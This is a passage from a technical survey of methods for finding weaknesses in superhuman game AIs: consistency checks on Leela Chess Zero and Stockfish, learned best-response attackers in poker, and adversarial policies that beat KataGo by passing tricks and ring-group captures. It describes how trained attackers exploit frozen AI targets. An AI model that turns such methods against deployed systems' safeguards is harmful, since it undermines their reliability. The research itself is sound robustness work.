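The networks targeted in 2022 used convolutional layers, which combine information from neighbouring points and spread it gradually across the board. KataGo has since released a network based on transformers, the design behind large language models, in which any point can influence any other directly. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new network misreads complicated fights less often with the same number of visits.

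In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how adding transformer layers affects known weaknesses in Go networks. They trained two networks on the same human games, one purely convolutional and one with some transformer layers. Accuracy on ladders was 59% for the convolutional network and 80% for the other, and a known attack based on ring-shaped groups succeeded 70% of the time against the first and 24% against the second. Both weaknesses involve patterns that stretch across the board. Relying too much on the last move is a different kind of error, which a network that processes the whole board at once could still make.

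## Chess positions on which Leela Chess Zero contradicts itself

Lan and colleagues could recognise a Go program's mistakes because they had an examiner that was normally stronger than the program. The best chess engines play better than any available examiner, so Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for errors without one in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They give an engine two positions that must have the same value. If its evaluations differ, at least one is wrong. Most of their tests are on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design.

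### Why the two evaluations must agree

Like AlphaZero, Leela evaluates a position from −1 to +1, always from the viewpoint of the player to move. Fluri and colleagues use four checks:

- **Forced move:** If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change the result of the game, so the position has the same value before and after.
- **Recommended move:** Leela's evaluation of a position is its estimate for the best move it has found. If Leela then makes that move, the evaluation should stay about the same. It may drift slightly as the end of the game gets closer, and Fluri and colleagues don't count that as a failure.
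- **Mirroring:** White and Black exchange their set-ups, and the turn passes to the other colour. Both colours follow the same rules, so the value for the player to move stays the same.
- **Rotation and reflection:** Only pawns and castling give a chessboard a direction. Without them, a player can turn the board or reflect it, even along a diagonal, and the game is the same.

Suppose White is in check and has one legal move, and Leela evaluates the position at 0.60. After the move it is Black's turn, so Leela now evaluates from Black's side, and a consistent answer would be −0.60. If Leela gives −0.05 instead, it rates White's chances at only 0.05, and the difference is

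$$|0.60 - 0.05| = 0.55$$

Both numbers estimate the same unknown value, so their errors add up to at least 0.55, and the larger error is at least 0.275. The check can't show which evaluation is wrong. It also misses any error that affects both positions equally. If White is losing but Leela gives White 0.60 both before and after the move, Leela still passes the check.

### How often Leela fails

For the first three checks, Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 middle-game positions from master games. Positions without pawns are rare there, so for rotations and reflections they generated 200,000 random pawnless positions, with the same four pieces on each side. They compared each of these with seven transformed copies and recorded the largest difference in evaluation. Leela searched 400 nodes per evaluation (a node corresponds to a visit in Go), which is enough for superhuman play.

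| Check | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large contradictions are rare. A difference above 0.5 occurred for roughly 120 recommended moves and 40 forced moves among the 400,000 master positions, and for about 180 of the random positions.

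The rates for the four checks are hard to compare. Rotation and reflection had seven chances to produce a large difference, on positions unlike those in normal games. Mirroring probably produced so few large differences because AlphaZero's design presents every board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so a mirrored position gives the network almost the same input.

More search makes Leela more consistent. For recommended moves, the rates changed as follows:

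| Nodes per evaluation | Difference above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | 1.0% | 0.06% | under 0.01% |
| 3,200 | 0.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

The first 100 nodes of search remove most of the large contradictions, and progress is slower after that. An eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 nodes cuts the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. Each doubling of the search removes about half of the differences above 0.25, and there is no sign of a search size at which they suddenly stop.

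### Searching for contradictions instead of sampling them

Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm to search for pawnless positions that Leela evaluates differently after a 180-degree rotation of the board. The algorithm starts with 1,000 random positions and selects those with the largest differences in evaluation. It then creates new positions by exchanging pieces between two boards and making small random changes, such as moving one piece. After up to 20 generations, it starts again with new random positions.

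With 1,600 nodes per evaluation and 50,000 positions per method, random sampling found differences above 0.75 in 0.01% of positions, or about five. Three runs of the genetic algorithm found them in 0.08% to 0.2% of positions, or about 40 to 100. The genetic algorithm found fewer small differences than random sampling, perhaps because it tested only the half-turn.

These counts don't show how many different weaknesses the search found. The algorithm keeps no archive, and 50,000 positions may descend from as few as three starting populations, so many of the failures are probably similar. One of the algorithm's random changes turns the board by 180°, which swaps the two positions in a pair, so the search could find the same contradiction twice. An archive with one cell for each combination of pieces would show whether Leela contradicts itself with many kinds of material or mainly with a few.

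### When a contradiction loses the game

A wrong evaluation harms play only if it leads to a worse move, and only the recommended-move check directly tests a decision. A contradiction at a forced move can't be a blunder, because the player has no choice. The random pawnless positions didn't come from games.

In one position from a master game, Leela plays Black, estimates its chance of winning at 68% and recommends moving a rook to e8. After the move, Leela's estimate drops to 0%, because White can now force checkmate. Fluri and colleagues call the move a blunder. It is the only losing move they describe, and they don't report how many others they found.

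The 120 or so recommended moves with a difference above 0.5 would be a good place to look for more. Some of them may be good moves that Leela underestimated afterwards, and in other positions every alternative may have been just as bad. A much deeper search of each position could distinguish these cases.

### Many contradictions with one cause in Stockfish

Stockfish, the other leading open-source engine, uses alpha-beta search, which skips moves once it can show that they won't affect the decision. Fluri and colleagues tested Stockfish 15.1 with enough search to match Leela's strength, and it also failed all four checks. When it used its neural network, 1.1% of recommended moves produced a difference above 0.5. The same disagreement can look larger in Stockfish than in Leela, because Stockfish gives +1 or −1 whenever it is confident enough, while Leela reserves those values for forced checkmates.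 The result therefore doesn't show that Stockfish is less consistent.

*Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (2023) reports similar contradictions in Stockfish 15, tested on more than 40,000 positions. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues reproduced them in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025) and looked for the cause. In the original tests, Stockfish looked only ten half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn), and many of the positions were random or came from puzzles. When Stockfish looked 20 half-moves ahead on positions from real games, disagreements of more than about 0.3 pawns almost disappeared.

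Some inconsistencies remained. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish searching 20 half-moves deep put one side ahead by 0.66 pawns, and by 2.17 pawns after the position was mirrored. From a depth of 25 half-moves on, the two evaluations agreed.

Much of the inconsistency comes from the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Transforming the board changes that order, which makes the search skip different moves. Martin and colleagues modified the program to use matching orders for both positions in a pair. When the search went ten half-moves deep, this removed the differences caused by mirroring in 95% of the random positions and 64% of those from real games. At 20 half-moves, it removed them in only 10% of the random positions and 5% of those from real games, but about half of the differences shrank to less than 0.4 pawns.

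The football study has no experiment of this kind. A single change to the program removed most of the contradictions in the shallow searches, so those contradictions had the same cause even though the positions looked different. Martin and colleagues call the behaviour a feature rather than a bug, because enforcing a consistent order would slow Stockfish down without making it stronger. That is a good reason not to change the program, but two different evaluations of the same position still can't both be right.

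Martin and colleagues tested Stockfish 15 and 16. No published study appears to have applied these checks to a later version, or to the transformer networks Leela has used in more recent tournaments.

### Language models that misread the board

In *Beyond Accuracy* (late 2025), Hu, Cao and colleagues ran similar tests on six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models received each position as a line of text listing the pieces row by row, and returned an evaluation in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). Hu and colleagues counted two evaluations as consistent if they were within 300 centipawns of each other, roughly the value of a knight or bishop.

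On 500 pawnless positions and their 180-degree rotations, the share of consistent pairs ranged from 1.6% to 10.6%. The models gave no evaluation 1,367 times in total for rotated positions, compared with 355 times for the originals. In 1,324 of the rotated cases, they wrongly described the position as illegal, most often (818 times) by reporting an extra king that was not on the board.

The language models apparently misread the text, perhaps because a half-turn of the board usually puts the white king where a black king normally stands. Leela receives the exact location of every piece, so its contradictions must arise later, in the network or the search. For both Leela and the language models, a failed check proves that an evaluation is wrong, but a language model's error may have nothing to do with how it judges chess positions.

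Refusals can't explain all of the inconsistencies, because GPT-5.1 gave ordinary scores to both positions in 366 of the rotated pairs, and 352 of those pairs had scores more than 300 centipawns apart. In the tests that mirrored the board, swapped the colours or described the position in words, between 13% and 41% of the pairs with ordinary scores were inconsistent, depending on the model. Newer models may do much better, especially since five of the six tested answered without reasoning first.

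### Fortresses and a varied team of AlphaZero players

A consistency check misses a mistake that an engine makes on both boards. Chess players have long constructed positions that expose such mistakes. Many are fortresses, in which the weaker side sets up a defence that the stronger side can't break. In a position by the physicist Roger Penrose, Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against a king and four pawns. But pawns block in the queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. An engine that counts Black's extra pieces will probably evaluate both this position and its mirror image as lost for White.

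Fortresses also arise in engine games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela, using a transformer network, built a fortress from a lost position and drew. After searching 11 billion nodes, Stockfish still evaluated the position at seven pawns in its own favor, and its evaluation stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves.

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tested whether a varied team of AlphaZero players would solve more of these positions than a single one. The ten players share one network, which receives the player's number as an extra input. Player 0 is rewarded only for results, while the others also earn a reward for putting their pieces on different squares from the most similar teammate. The reward contains the factor

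$$1 - \left(\frac{d}{\ell_0}\right)^3$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two players' average piece placements and $\ell_0$ is the desired distance. The factor is positive for players who are too similar, zero at the desired distance and negative beyond it, so that players don't become different at the expense of playing well.

Each player searched every puzzle separately, with 100 million simulations, and a rule then chose one player's answer without knowing the solution. The results for the three hardest sets were:

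| Puzzle set | Single AlphaZero | Player 0 | Team, chosen answer | Team, at least one correct | Stockfish 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose positions and fortresses (53) | 45% | 50% | 50% | 55% | 57% |
| Challenge set (15) | 30% | 42% | 42% | 53% | 51% |
| Hard puzzles from a chess forum (200) | 66% | 68% | 78% | 84% | 88% |

On the Penrose set, the team solved only about five more positions than a single AlphaZero, even when a correct answer from any player counted, and each system had only one training run at this scale. The choosing rule did no better there than player 0 alone. Having ten chances to find a solution doesn't fully explain the team's advantage, because on a separate set of puzzles, smaller versions of the team beat their best player even when it had the same number of attempts. A varied team could therefore also help a tester, since a position that only some players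 solve is a likely weakness of the others.

Zahavy and colleagues also let a smaller AlphaZero start half of its training games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions. Its score on the Penrose set rose from 4% to 96%. They then trained it on 36 of the 53 positions and tested it on the other 17. When the positions were split at random, AlphaZero had practised on variants of the test positions, and it solved 15 of the 17. When the 17 were one of Penrose's two positions and all its variants, it solved only two. Training fixed the weakness across close variants but barely helped with another kind of blocked position, so the set contains more than one separate weakness but far fewer than 53.

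## Learned best responses as a measure of weakness

The searches in Go and chess looked for positions that a program misjudges. Poker researchers more often estimate a policy's exploitability by building or training the strongest attacker they can and reporting how much it wins. The attacker's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability and can be far below the true value. In one poker experiment, the estimate was negative when the true value was positive.

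The rock-paper-scissors policy that plays rock half the time loses 0.25 of a point per game to constant paper. Constant rock only breaks even against it and constant scissors loses 0.25, so a search that tried only those two would find no weakness.

A high score for the attacker proves that the policy is weak, but a low score can mean either that the policy is hard to exploit or that the attacker is bad at exploiting it.

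### Exact calculation in small games

Against a frozen target, finding the best response is a single-player planning problem. An exact calculation starts at the final positions and works backwards, choosing the best action at each decision. Hidden information makes this harder because the attacker has to choose the same action in all positions that look the same to it. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where neither player sees the other's marks, the calculation weights each possible board by how often the target policy leads to it, then picks the move with the highest weighted average value.

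Rudolph and colleagues made this practical for five games with about 6 to 27 million information states, which are the possible records of what a player has seen and done. Their software stores the players' possible sequences of actions instead of the full game tree, which takes roughly a thousandth of the space. The standard library, OpenSpiel, ran out of memory on all five games. *NashDreamer* (2026) uses the same software to test agents that learn a model of the game they play. It evaluates their policies under the game's true rules, so an error in an agent's model can't hide a weakness.

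Most earlier studies measured exact exploitability only in toy games such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information states. Rudolph and colleagues consider such games a different problem from large ones. A Leduc policy needs precise probabilities for a few situations that keep recurring, while a policy for a large game has to play well in situations it has never encountered.

Exact measurement is also harder when the target searches before each move, because the calculation requires the target's choice in every situation that could arise. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) ran several search methods at every decision point of three small games and merged the results into complete strategies. One method came from Ataraxos, a program that beats the best human players of Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. In two of the games, a different method seemed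 to make the strongest starting policies slightly more exploitable, even with extra time, so more search before each move does not guarantee a better worst case.

### Local best response in poker

Two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes has about $10^{14}$ decision points, few enough to calculate a best response exactly. The no-limit game, where players can bet any number of their chips, has around $10^{160}$. In both games, each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h), where the big blind is the larger of two forced bets. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/h.

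Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a cheap attacker for the no-limit game, called local best response (LBR). It looks only one action ahead:

1. List the pairs of private cards that the target might hold, at first with equal probabilities.
2. After each action by the target, multiply the probability of each pair by how often the target would take that action with those cards, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
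3. For each bet under consideration, calculate how often the target would fold, and the attacker's chance of winning if it doesn't.
4. Choose the action with the highest expected winnings, on the assumption that nobody bets again.

The expected winnings from a bet are

$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\big[w(P+a) - (1-w)(c+a)\big]$$

where $P$ is the pot, $c$ is the number of chips the attacker needs to match the target's last bet, $a$ is the number it adds on top, $f$ is the probability that the target folds, and $w$ is the attacker's chance of winning if the target calls.

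Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the attacker can either check, which costs nothing, or bet 10. The target would fold 60% of the hands it might hold. The attacker has a 25% chance of winning against the hands that remain, and a 30% chance against all of them together. Checking is worth 0.30 × 10 = 3 chips. Betting is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (0.25 \times 20 - 0.75 \times 10) = 5$$

so the attacker bluffs. It can calculate this only because it has access to the target's exact probabilities for every hand. Testing TiZero required no such access.

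A target that always calls shows how much the result depends on the attacker's options. If both players have 200 big blinds, the best response waits for the last shared card and bets everything whenever its chance of winning is above 50%. It does so in half of all hands and wins three quarters of them, for an average of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \left(\tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4}\right) \times 200 = 50$$

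big blinds per hand. An LBR attacker that can only fold or call wins nothing from the same target. If it can also bet the size of the pot or all its chips, it wins 34 big blinds per hand, because it bets everything as soon as it is the favourite and later cards sometimes turn against it. If it may bet only in the last two rounds, it wins 49. Taking options away makes this attacker stronger, since it can't plan to wait.

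Lisý and Bowling then attacked bots from a yearly competition for poker programs. The table shows LBR's winnings against Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016, and against a large bot that was not in the competition:

| LBR's options | Slumbot (mbb/h) | Act1 (mbb/h) | Large bot (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold and call, all rounds | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds only | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
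| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Less than 24 mbb/h separated the top three bots in their matches against each other, but LBR won thousands of mbb/h from the two it played, Slumbot and Act1. Each would lose far less to LBR by folding every hand than by playing its normal strategy. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, but LBR's best result against Slumbot was higher than its best result against Act1.

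Lisý and Bowling could also separate two causes of weakness by changing which bet sizes LBR could use. The competition bots treat similar hands as identical. Their strategies also cover only a few bet sizes, and they round any other bet to one of these. When LBR uses only bet sizes that a bot's strategy covers, the bot doesn't round, so its losses must come from how it groups hands. Most of Slumbot's losses come from this grouping.

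The large bot has the opposite weakness. It distinguishes every hand but considers only pot-sized and all-in bets. When the attacker is limited to those bets, a full best response wins only 90 mbb/h and LBR loses 536, so LBR's result has the wrong sign. When LBR can use other bet sizes, it wins 2,403. Unusual bet sizes play the same role here as paper did in the rock-paper-scissors example.

### Opponents trained by reinforcement learning

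Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) ran LBR against their own poker program in *OpenHoldem*, a set of tools for testing such programs. LBR lost about 336 mbb/h over 40,000 hands, which they take as a sign of low exploitability, though not as proof that the program is flawless. It is a weak sign, because LBR lost even more to Lisý and Bowling's large bot when LBR was limited to the wrong bets.

Li and colleagues also recommend training an attacker by reinforcement learning, although the only result they report is from LBR. A frozen target behaves like a fixed part of the environment, like the physics in the football simulator, so the attacker can use ordinary single-agent learning methods. It can learn to wait for a better moment to bet, and it needs enough games against the target but not the target's probabilities.

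*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained attackers against Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, with a separate attacker for each seat at the table. The attackers' winnings fell to about 0.25 units per round against later versions of Solly. Solly may have become harder to exploit, or its weaknesses may only have become harder for the attackers to learn.

*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) studies games with many agents and uses three attackers to reduce the risk of relying on a poor one. One looks a single step ahead, and the other two learn by different methods. Each gets 50,000 practice games, and the highest average over 1,000 test games becomes the estimate. It is still a lower bound, because all three attackers could miss a weakness. Luck inflates this estimate much less than it inflates MADRID's scores, because those come from only eight games each.

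### ISMCTS-BR: tree search against a fixed opponent

Timbers and colleagues combine LBR's exact knowledge of the target with the learning method of AlphaZero. Their attacker, ISMCTS-BR, uses a neural network and a tree search, and chooses a move as follows:

1. Calculate the probability of everything the target might be hiding, such as its cards, from the target's policy and its actions so far.
2. Draw one possibility at random according to these probabilities.
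3. Play forward from there. On the attacker's turns, choose moves with an AlphaZero-style rule that balances good results against exploration. On the target's turns, use the target's own policy.
4. On reaching a new position, evaluate it and update the averages, as in AlphaZero.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then choose a move according to how often the search tried each one.

The network also trains the same way as AlphaZero's. The main difference is in step 3. AlphaZero's search assumes the opponent will look for the best reply, while ISMCTS-BR assumes the target will make its usual mistakes, so it can set traps that would fail against other opponents.

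Step 1 matters too, because earlier versions of this search sampled the hidden information with the wrong probabilities. They could beat simple agents but would not reach the exact best response, however long they ran.

Timbers and colleagues first tested the method where they could compare it with exact values. In seven small games, they attacked imperfect approximations of equilibrium play, and ISMCTS-BR reached between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact figure. In hold'em with fixed bet sizes, they compared it with LBR against three simple targets. The results are in mbb/h, added over both seats:

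| Target | ISMCTS-BR | LBR | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,270 | 2,310 | 2,330 |
| Plays at random | 7,960 | 5,690 | 8,800 |

LBR assumes that nobody bets again, which suits a target that always calls but not one that raises at random. The learned attacker doesn't depend on such an assumption.

However, ISMCTS-BR's success against simple targets did not carry over to Slumbot. It won 1,259 mbb/h from a reconstruction of the 2016 version. LBR had won less than that when it could act freely in all four rounds, but it won 4,020, more than three times as much, when Lisý and Bowling made it wait for the last two. The reconstruction may differ a little from the original, but probably not enough to explain the gap. ISMCTS-BR is the more general method, yet it missed most of a weakness that LBR, a simple rule adjusted by people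 who knew poker, had already exposed.

### Why exact exploitability is uninformative in Go

In poker, a good policy can have an exploitability close to zero, and a better policy can come closer. Go has no such scale, because a game normally ends in a win or a loss. Suppose that White wins with perfect play, and that a program playing White always makes the same move in the same position. If any sequence of moves by Black leads the program into a losing mistake, Black can repeat those moves, play perfectly afterwards and win every game. Otherwise, Black never wins. The program's exploitability as White is therefore either zero or the maximum.

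Some randomness in the program's moves would not help much over a long game. If Black can steer towards positions where each of the program's next 100 moves has a 5% chance of losing the game, White survives with a probability of only

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

Weak and strong programs may therefore have nearly the same exploitability, even though the strong programs' mistakes are much harder to find.

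An approximate measure can hit the same ceiling in other games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained attackers against agents from several training methods and used the attackers' success rate to estimate how weak the agents were. For three of the methods, the rates were between 90% and 96%, and most of the differences were within the margins of error. These rates show that the agents are weak, but they are too close together to rank the agents.

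Timbers and colleagues suggest also considering the effort needed to learn an exploit. They trained ISMCTS-BR against two policies in Leduc poker. One always folds, and the other came from an equilibrium-finding algorithm that they stopped after seven rounds. Their exact exploitabilities are almost equal, at 1 and 1.01, but ISMCTS-BR took longer to learn to exploit the second. To exploit the first, it only has to learn to bet.

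Timbers and colleagues attacked two AlphaZero-style Go programs that differed in how their networks learned to evaluate positions. Program A won only 23% of its games against program B, but their learned attacker, ISMCTS-BR, won about 40% of its games against B and only about 20% against A. They conclude that A, the weaker player, is less exploitable. But perfect opponents might beat both programs every time, in which case the experiment shows only that this attacker learned to beat B faster than it learned to beat A.

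The attacker's win rate rose to around 90% when it trained first against a target that searched one position per move, then against targets that searched more and more, up to the full 800. This supports the same reading, because neither the target's design nor its final search budget had changed. The effort needed to find an exploit therefore depends on the attacker as much as on the target, and is only useful for comparing targets that face the same attacker, training schedule and budget. Copying an exploit may take far less effort than finding it.

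People can also serve as attackers, though they can play only a small number of games. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion, played 20 games against the program Ataraxos over three weeks. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, had time to prepare between games, and earned extra money for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

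Niemeijer, an expert who was looking for a weakness, didn't find a reliable one in 20 games. This is better evidence than 20 wins against opponents who each play once. Twenty games is still a tiny search compared with the attackers' 50,000 practice games in *Mean-Field Diffuser*. ISMCTS-BR in its published form could not replace Niemeijer in this search, because Stratego has more than $10^{33}$ arrangements of the pieces, far too many to assign each a probability. An attacker that learns only from playing games would not have this problem.

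### How exploitability differs from estimated regret

Exploitability measures play from the usual start against any possible opponent, while the regret estimate for TiZero measures play from a chosen start against a fixed opponent, so either can be high while the other is low.

In a hypothetical game, two players normally play one round of rock-paper-scissors. A tester can also start the game from a penalty position, which never arises in ordinary play. There, one player can shoot, which always scores a point, or wait, which scores nothing. The reference policy plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, and shoots in the penalty position.

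| Target policy | Exploitability | Estimated regret at the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Plays all three equally often, and waits at the penalty | 0 | 1 |
| Always plays rock, and shoots at the penalty | 1 | 0 |

No opponent can exploit the first policy, because its mistake never arises in a normal game. The second policy handles the penalty correctly but loses every normal game to an opponent that plays paper.

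A tester who added the usual start to the regret test could still miss the second policy's weakness. The reference policy earns an average of 0 against constant rock, and constant rock also earns 0 against itself, so the estimated regret is 0. A reference policy that always plays paper would earn 1 and expose the weakness.

With the best response as the reference policy, the two measures agree at the usual start of any symmetric zero-sum game, meaning one in which both sides have the same chances. A policy's average score against itself is then 0, and so is the value of the game, which gives

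$$V(b, t) - V(t, t) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', t) - 0 = \text{expl}(t)$$

where $t$ is the target and $b$ its best response. Football is nearly symmetric, so TiZero's true regret over a full match from the kick-off would be close to its exploitability. MADRID's estimates differ because it uses other starting positions, very short games, and existing policies in place of the best response.

Those restrictions make MADRID a poor measure of how badly TiZero could lose a match, but its results are easier to act on. An exploitability estimate is a single number, so someone has to study the attacker's games to find out what went wrong. A level with high regret identifies a position that TiZero plays badly, and the reference policy shows a better way to play it.

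### One number for any number of exploits

Neither exploitability nor a learned attacker's win rate counts separate exploits, so a repair can go unnoticed. Suppose two unrelated tricks each beat a Go program every time, and its developers fix the weakness behind one. The program's exploitability stays at the maximum. A learned attacker's win rate would not change if it had learned only the trick that still works. If it had learned only the other trick, its win rate may fall, which would wrongly suggest that the program had become less exploitable.

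Training several attackers doesn't solve this by itself. *Mean-Field Diffuser* uses only the best of its three scores, so its estimate would be the same whether the other two attackers had found the same exploit or different ones. A tester could keep all three attackers and compare how they win. But attackers with the same reward may all learn whichever exploit is easiest to find, so the comparison might still reveal only one weakness.

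A more direct approach, suggested by Lisý and Bowling's experiments, is to find one exploit, forbid the actions it depends on, such as unusual bet sizes, and train a new attacker from scratch. If the new attacker also wins, it has found another way to beat the target, though both ways might rely on the same underlying mistake. If it loses, the target may have no other weakness, or the attacker may have failed to find one.

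## The trained opponent that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues carried out this kind of experiment on KataGo. They trained an opponent that won by getting KataGo to end the game too early, blocked that trick, and trained a new opponent from scratch. The new one captures a large ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo evaluates as safe. It won 97.3% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a superhuman setting.

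### What the attacker may do

The attacker plays one side of an ordinary game of Go, so it can only place stones or pass. Outside the game, it can feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output. It can't read the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which stay fixed throughout. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access to it.

With enough computation, this training might produce a better Go player than KataGo, and its wins would then be little evidence of any particular weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore report how much computation the attackers needed and check for non-transitivity. Both attackers beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, so they can't be winning through general skill.

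### Training on one side's moves

In self-play, KataGo could learn from both players' moves. The attacker plays against KataGo instead and learns only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns as well would teach it to imitate KataGo.

The attacker's small network needs about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network does to evaluate a position. It starts with random weights, partly because the attacker has no access to KataGo's, and partly to encourage it to explore unusual strategies. A random player loses almost every game against a strong program, which makes it hard to learn which moves were better. Training the attacker with KataGo's method helps because the network also learns to predict details such as who will own each point of the board, which it can learn even from lost games.

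The attacker also needs a different tree search, because the usual one would simulate KataGo's moves as if KataGo played like the attacker. Wang and colleagues use the same principle as ISMCTS-BR, the learned attacker from poker, but Go has no hidden cards to guess. On KataGo's turns, the search samples a move from the probabilities that KataGo's network gives. Its averages include only positions where the attacker is to move or the game is over. The search makes 600 visits before each move.

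Suppose KataGo's network gives a probability of 0.9 to a move that loses to a trap. A normal search would look for KataGo's best reply and score the trap as a failure. The attacker's search plays the losing move in nine tenths of its visits to that position, so it scores the trap as usually successful.

This model of KataGo is exact only when KataGo plays without search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's whole search at each of its turns, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. With 600 visits for the attacker and 4,096 for KataGo, one move could take about 2.5 million evaluations. Wang and colleagues trained with the faster version, although a partial simulation might have helped. They examined five games in which the attacker had a winning position against KataGo with a million visits and then lost. Simulating KataGo with 100 visits was enough to find the winning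 move in three games, and 100,000 visits were enough in all five.

### A rising schedule of opponents

To give the attacker a chance of winning early on, Wang and colleagues started with weaker versions of KataGo. The second attacker first played an early saved version without search. Whenever it won more than half of its games, it moved on to a later version, until it reached the strongest network available at the time. They then repeatedly doubled KataGo's search, from 1 visit up to 131,072. From 2 visits onwards, the attacker had to win 75% of its games before moving up.

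| | First attacker | Second attacker | KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 92,000 | 1.01 million | 56.6 million |
| Computation, in days on one V100 graphics processor | 20.4 | 2,223 | at least 15,881 |
| Share of KataGo's computation | 0.13% | 14% | |

The second attacker played less than 2% as many games as KataGo had, but used 14% as much computation, because KataGo's long searches in the later games took a lot of computation. An earlier version of the attacker, which had used 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, already won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

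### The first exploit: passing too early

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Computer programs often use the Tromp-Taylor rules to score the final board. Under these rules, each player gets a point for every stone they have on the board and for every empty point in a region that touches only their stones. An empty region that touches both colours gives points to neither player.

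*Pass attack*, from FAR AI, where several members of the team work, describes how the first attacker uses this rule. The attacker takes one corner and scatters weak stones over the rest of the board, and KataGo surrounds them. KataGo could easily capture these stones, but it passes first. The attacker then passes too, which ends the game. The attacker scores its corner, while KataGo gets nothing for the empty points around the scattered stones, because those regions touch both colours.

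Wang and colleagues analysed 250 of these games against KataGo without search. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them and won the other three. After KataGo's last move, its network predicted a win by about 134 points on average, but one more pass would make KataGo lose by about 86.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. When KataGo searched with 8 visits, the attacker's win rate fell to 15%, or to 88% if the attacker used a more compute-intensive search that models KataGo accurately. At 32 visits, even the attacker with this search no longer worked. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022), the first version of the study, had reported a win rate above 80% against KataGo with enough search to be nearly superhuman. The later, much lower figures come from tests with settings closer to those of real matches.

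### Was it a mistake or a technicality?

When people play Go, they normally agree at the end of the game on which stones are dead, meaning that they could not escape capture, and remove them before counting. KataGo would win the games above by a wide margin under that procedure. Lan and colleagues therefore object that the attacker still loses by any realistic judgement. Several Go players made the same objection in a LessWrong discussion, also titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*.

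Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. Its network receives the current rules as part of its input, and the ruleset used in the tests was at least as common in training as any other. That ruleset removes some dead stones automatically, but only where the opponent couldn't capture the surrounding stones even with unlimited moves in a row, and KataGo's stones were not that secure. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass more readily against people.

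Some participants in the discussion withdrew their claim that KataGo had been playing by different rules. The strongest evidence against it is that KataGo stops passing once it searches a little, under the same rules. The pass is therefore a real mistake by the network, but a minor one in normal use, because even weak settings usually include more than 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick by patching KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside completely secure territory. The first attacker lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program. The patched program otherwise played about as well as before, winning 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used 2,048 visits.

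### The second exploit: a ring of stones

The empty points next to a group of connected stones, which an opponent must fill to capture it, are its liberties. The second attacker, trained against the patched program, wins by capturing one very large group:

1. It places a small group of stones in an area where KataGo is strong.
2. KataGo surrounds the small group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
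3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures it.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move. The attacker placed the small group around move 20 and began to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with a move that a person with a few months' experience might find. KataGo often rates its winning chances above 99% until just before the capture.

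The attacker used 600 visits in all of these matches:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate against the patched program | Against the original |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,048 games | 100% of 1,000 games |
| 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 games | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
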